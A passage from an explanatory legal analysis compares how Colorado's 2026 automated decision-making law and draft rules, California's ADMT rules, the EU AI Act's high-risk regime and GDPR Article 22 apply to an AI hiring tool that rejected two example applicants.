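The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's Department of Law $46,190 for the Act's first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law covering employers, lenders and landlords across the state. Enforcement will probably depend on complaints from people who received a disclosure or realized they should have received one.

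### The presumption of material influence

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and allows rules defining "materially influence". According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the department filed its first draft on 11 August, issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The rules were still in draft then, and the final wording may differ.

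In August, the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two standards for when an output is de minimis. Under Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it may be de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, suggests that companies would find it easier to argue under Standard 2 that their tools fall outside the Act.

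Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that the interim draft adopted Standard 2. This is a big concession to business. Under Standard 2, a score that accounts for a fifth of a hiring decision might be de minimis, even though it is not trivial in any ordinary sense.

Both August standards presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output or saw only what the tool let through, and the decision was consistent with the output. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence. Under Standard 2, that evidence may show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result, and had the authority and expertise to decide on that basis.

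Crenshaw objected that the presumption, which the interim draft kept, confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently agrees with an accurate tool would trigger it, so companies would have less reason to pay for human review. Agreement doesn't prove influence, but the presumption only requires the company to produce evidence. The company knows how its recruiter worked, which an applicant has no way of finding out.

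For B, the result depends on the scores and the recruiter's records. If B scored 72 and the 20 applicants who got through all scored above 85, the rejection is consistent with the score and the presumption applies. The employer could rebut it by showing that the recruiter studied B's experience and references and gave them much more weight than the score. If B outscored most of those 20, the presumption probably doesn't apply.

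### Does a fixed cut-off rebut the presumption?

In A's case, the tool screened out the file before anyone could read it, and the rejection matched the score, so the August presumption clearly applies. But the employer might point out that it rejected everyone who scored below 60, and Crenshaw lists "consistently applied hard cut-offs" among the interim draft's grounds for rebutting the presumption.

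That argument should fail if the cut-off applies to the tool's own score. August's Standard 1 accepted "other" documented factors that settle a decision, such as a minimum grade point average. A grade average exists independently of the tool, so a company that rejects everyone below a 3.0 can say the tool made no difference. But the employer rejected A for scoring below 60, and the tool produced that score. The statute gives scoring as an example of how an output affects a decision.

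The draft disclosure rules also count against the employer. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026 draft) would require deployers to tell people about any factor that led to automatic denial. One example is a grant program that uses covered ADMT to check incomes against a $75,000 limit. This requirement would make little sense if a fixed limit always took a decision outside the Act.

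Crenshaw noticed a conflict between the draft's examples and its grounds for rebuttal, and wants to resolve it the other way, by excluding tools that apply preset human criteria entirely. If the final rules excluded tools that apply a preset cut-off to a predictive score, an employer could avoid the Act by letting software reject people with no human review. The attorney general should say explicitly that the cut-off must concern something other than the tool's output.

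### What the draft rules would give A

Under the August draft, the employer would have to tell A the principal reasons for the rejection, A's score, and the personal data behind it. The statute doesn't explicitly require principal reasons, so the draft restores that part of the 2024 Act. If A corrected a wrong employment date, A could ask the employer to rerun the decision process with the correct date, whereas in California a correction doesn't reopen the decision.

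The draft standard for human review requires, where feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. The reviewer can't use ADMT for the review, and management can't influence the result. The employer has 45 days to respond with specific reasons and, where possible, must suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime.

Whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on factors such as the harm to the person, the employer's size, and the cost and likely value of the review. The employer has to prove that a review isn't reasonable. If 35 of the rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took five minutes, the reviewer would need about three hours. An employer with $40 million in revenue would struggle to prove that this was unreasonable.

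The employer could more easily do a very limited review. In one of the draft's examples, a shopper is refused a store credit card and asks for human review. The reviewer checks only that the tool worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold. An employer could try the same with A by confirming that the tool gave A a 52 and that 52 is less than 60. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. A would do better to explain what the tool missed and send evidence of it, since the draft says such a limited review would likely have to consider the new evidence.

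The Chamber wants fewer of these requirements. Crenshaw called the interim draft's review standard more prescriptive than the statute, and warned that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a company's model operates. Crenshaw also opposed making deployers name their data sources, because the statute mentions "categories". That argument is weak because the statute calls for the categories of personal data and, separately, its sources.

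The Chamber's complaint about timing is stronger. It asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published, because companies may otherwise see the rules only shortly before they take effect. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but that promise isn't binding. Technology and banking groups also complained about the schedule at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

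EPIC testified at the same hearing and joined the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and the advocacy group Fairplay in pressing for stronger rules. In earlier comments, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026) had cited the CFA's calls for companies to search for less discriminatory algorithms, which the 2026 Act does not require them to do.

### Meeting both states' rules on 1 January

California's ADMT duties and Colorado's 2026 Act take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls their thresholds "vastly different". Colorado's Act has no equivalent of the CCPA's revenue and data tests, and it covers nonprofits. A firm with $10 million in revenue that has no ADMT duties in California may have to make the full set of disclosures in Colorado.

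The employer in the example is covered in both states and can combine some of the work. California requires the more detailed notice before use, so the employer could write one notice to California's standard and add Colorado's instructions for getting more information. After a rejection, Colorado requires the employer to send its disclosure within 30 days, while California lets it wait for a request. Much of the content overlaps, so the employer could send the same explanation to everyone it rejects.

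Human review is harder to combine across the two states. California's hiring exception may free the employer from offering either an opt-out or an appeal, but Colorado has no such exception. If the employer sets up a review process for Colorado, it could also use it for Californians' appeals, but it would have to check California's separate requirements. It would still need a risk assessment for California.

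A process outside California's rules may still fall under Colorado's. If the recruiter's review counts as human involvement, California's rules don't cover B's rejection, even if the score weighed heavily. To show that the rejection is also outside Colorado's rules, the employer would need evidence that the rest of B's file mattered significantly more than the score.

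## The EU AI Act's high-risk regime

The EU AI Act still contains most of what Colorado dropped in 2026, including risk management and checks for bias. The heaviest duties fall on the provider (the developer), which must meet them before selling the system, but the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. The Act also gives rejected applicants no right to have the decision reconsidered, so applicants in Germany who want to contest a rejection have to use the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

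### Which systems are high-risk

Coverage in California and Colorado depends on how a business reached a particular decision, while coverage under the AI Act depends on the system's intended purpose. This is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A tool sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk whether the employer lets it reject people by itself or has a recruiter read every file. If applicants A and B live in Germany, the Act covers both.

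The text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains two routes into the high-risk category, both in Article 6. The first is for AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as some medical devices and lifts. The second is a list of uses in Annex III. For decisions about individuals, the list includes systems intended for:

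- hiring, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates;
- managing workers, including promotion, termination, monitoring, and assigning tasks on the basis of behavior or personal traits;
- education, including admission, evaluating what students have learned, and detecting cheating in tests;
- assessing creditworthiness, except to detect fraud;
- pricing life and health insurance;
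- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare.

The high-risk list doesn't include private housing, so a landlord's tenant-screening tool is probably outside it unless the tool also assesses creditworthiness. To be high-risk, a system must also count as AI, meaning it infers how to produce its outputs. A points formula a manager wrote by hand would probably not qualify, so we assume the employer's scoring tool learned from past hiring data.

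Article 6(3) lets a listed system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The exception is for systems that:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting résumés into a single format;
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
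- do preparatory work, such as translating an applicant's documents.

A system that profiles people can never use this exception. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and gives predicting performance at work as an example. The scoring tool does this, so it is high-risk even if the recruiter barely looks at the scores. Colorado's 2026 Act also has a "materially influence" test, but an employer there can argue about each decision, while an EU vendor must classify its tool before selling it.

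A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can demand the documentation, overrule the classification, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. This is an advantage over California, where a business that decides it is outside the ADMT rules doesn't have to record why.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines, with examples, on classifying AI systems as high-risk by 2 February 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. They are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that a consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version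 by the end of the year.

### What the provider must do

Before selling the scoring tool, the vendor must:

1. set up a risk management process that identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from misuse, and reduces them to an acceptable level;
2. use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, examine them for bias, and take appropriate measures against any it finds;
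3. write technical documentation covering the tool's logic, its data, its accuracy for particular groups, and signed and dated test reports;
4. build the tool so that it automatically keeps logs;
5. give the employer instructions that state the tool's accuracy, limitations and known risks;
6. design the tool so that a person can understand its output, watch for over-reliance on it, and override or stop it;
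7. achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
8. assess whether the tool conforms to these requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and machinery;
9. register itself and the tool in the EU database.

The vendor must also have a quality management system. After the sale, it must monitor the tool in use, and correct, withdraw or recall it if the tool does not comply with the rules. The vendor must keep the documentation for ten years.

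Suppose the vendor tests the tool on 1,000 past applications, half of them from women, and 36% of the men but 24% of the women score at least 60. The vendor would not have had to run this test in California or Colorado, but in the EU it would have to look for such a gap, investigate it and try to reduce it. The EU AI Act doesn't set a maximum gap or a minimum accuracy. The vendor decides what is "appropriate" and "acceptable", with help from technical standards, which were late.

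For systems used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits, the Act requires only an internal assessment by the vendor, though independent bodies can have a role in assessing biometric systems. A CE mark on a hiring tool therefore means that the vendor believes the tool complies. The assessment still produces records that an authority can demand, and a vendor that signed a false declaration would find it hard to claim it did not know.

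### What the employer must do

The employer, as the deployer, must use the tool according to the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the tool may present a serious risk, the employer must stop using it and alert the vendor and the authorities.

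Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell people when it uses a listed system to make or assist decisions about them. Both A and B would get this notice, but under the Act the notice doesn't have to explain how the tool works.

The Act's human oversight requirement means that the overseer must be able to understand the tool and override it, but a person need not review each decision. An employer could still let the tool reject 700 people whose files nobody reads. For biometric identification, however, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

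A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés could therefore become the provider of a hiring tool and have to complete all nine steps. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

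Breaches of most provider and deployer duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two. An employer with $40 million in revenue and fewer than 750 staff could be fined at most about $1.2 million, less than the $1.9 million that California could in theory demand for 700 missing notices.

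### Fundamental rights, explanations and complaints

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, and who it is likely to affect. They must also describe the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

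The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, including the one in the example. A public university that used the same tool to hire a lecturer would have to do the assessment.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike California's right to an explanation, it still applies when a human is sufficiently involved, so it may be useful to B.

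Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act doesn't guarantee the complainant a ruling or provide an appeal against the decision made using the AI system. An applicant could prove that the vendor never tested the tool for bias and still have no right under the Act to have the application reconsidered.

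The Act does not list breaches of Articles 27 and 86 among those that carry the €15 million or 3% fines, so penalties for them depend largely on each member state's law.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

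The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance too much, because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were late. That is a fair point, since a vendor can't easily tell what "appropriate accuracy" requires without a standard. But applicants will go without the protection because of a delay that public institutions and standards bodies caused.

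The more serious problem is the exemption for systems already on the market. If a vendor lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives vendors 16 more months to qualify for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but tools for private employers have no final deadline. The exemption gives vendors a reason not to redesign old tools, though many will do so and lose it.

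The exemption may also weaken Article 86. Articles 85 and 86 were not postponed, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also covers the companies that use them. If B asked for an explanation under Article 86 today, the employer would have a good argument for refusing.

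### The right to contest comes from the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Kaminski and Urban discussed this right in 2021.

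A's rejection fits Article 22 well. The tool made the decision alone, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The employer would probably argue that automation was necessary to enter into a contract with whoever it hired. In 2018 guidance, Europe's data protection authorities accepted that this might be true of an employer with tens of thousands of applications. This employer had 1,000, and spending 58 hours reviewing the 700 rejected files would have been tedious but feasible. Consent is also a weak basis, because an applicant who needs the job can't easily refuse.

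The rejection was therefore probably unlawful. This puts A in a stronger position than in California, where the hiring exception may leave A without even an appeal. If the employer could justify the automation, A could still insist that a person review the application, and the employer would normally have a month to respond. Article 22 doesn't specify when that person must change the result.

B's case depends on how much the recruiter relied on the score. The leading ruling is the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score predicting whether a customer would repay, and the bank refused the customer a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer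 could be left without an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have made any decision to explain.

According to the referring German court, a low score almost always led to a refusal. B could make a similar argument if the 20 applicants who got through were the 20 with the highest scores, but it would fail if the recruiter often departed from the ranking. *SCHUFA* doesn't fit B's case perfectly, because a credit agency produces scores on its own account, while a hiring vendor usually processes data on the employer's behalf. B's complaint would then be against the employer, and the main issue would be whether the recruiter's review was real. Still, the ruling makes the score's actual influence important, as Colorado's test does.

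### What A can find out

The Court considered explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know why, but Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, cited trade secrecy.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be acceptable to explain how much different data would have changed the outcome. The employer might tell A that the tool gave a score of 52 and would have given 63 without a two-year gap in employment. A could then argue that the gap was for parental leave and should not have counted.

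The ruling also requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. In California the business makes that judgment itself, at least at first.

This right to an explanation is tied to the kind of automated decision that Article 22 covers. If the recruiter's review takes B's rejection outside Article 22, B may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, and it is uncertain when that article applies. B can still ask for a copy of the personal data the employer holds, which would normally include the score.

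The GDPR also partly compensates for the employer's exemption from the fundamental rights assessment. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. This specifically includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them, whether or not a human makes the final choice. The employer must describe the processing, assess its necessity and proportionality, and identify the risks to people's rights and the measures to address them. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before proceeding. The AI Act will require the employer to use the vendor's instructions in this assessment.

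For a German applicant in December 2026, the GDPR is much more useful than the AI Act. A company that violates Article 22 of the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and smaller companies don't get a lower cap. The applicant can also sue for compensation for any damage, which neither California's ADMT rules nor Colorado's 2026 Act allows.

### Will Article 22 survive?

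In November 2025, the Commission proposed a separate bill to amend Article 22. The bill would have allowed automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a human could have made them. That would have removed A's best argument, which was that a recruiter could have read the files.

The privacy group Noyb called the proposed GDPR changes "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*. The member states' governments also seem to have had doubts. A draft compromise in the Council, where they negotiate, dropped the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

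The bill had not passed by June 2026, when the Council was still reworking it, according to Barczentewicz (2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. Barczentewicz objected that the Council was cutting back the reform and leaving more of the law to the regulators whose strict readings had made it necessary. Negotiations with Parliament could still restore the Commission's wording, but until a new text becomes law, A can rely on Article 22 as the Court has interpreted it.
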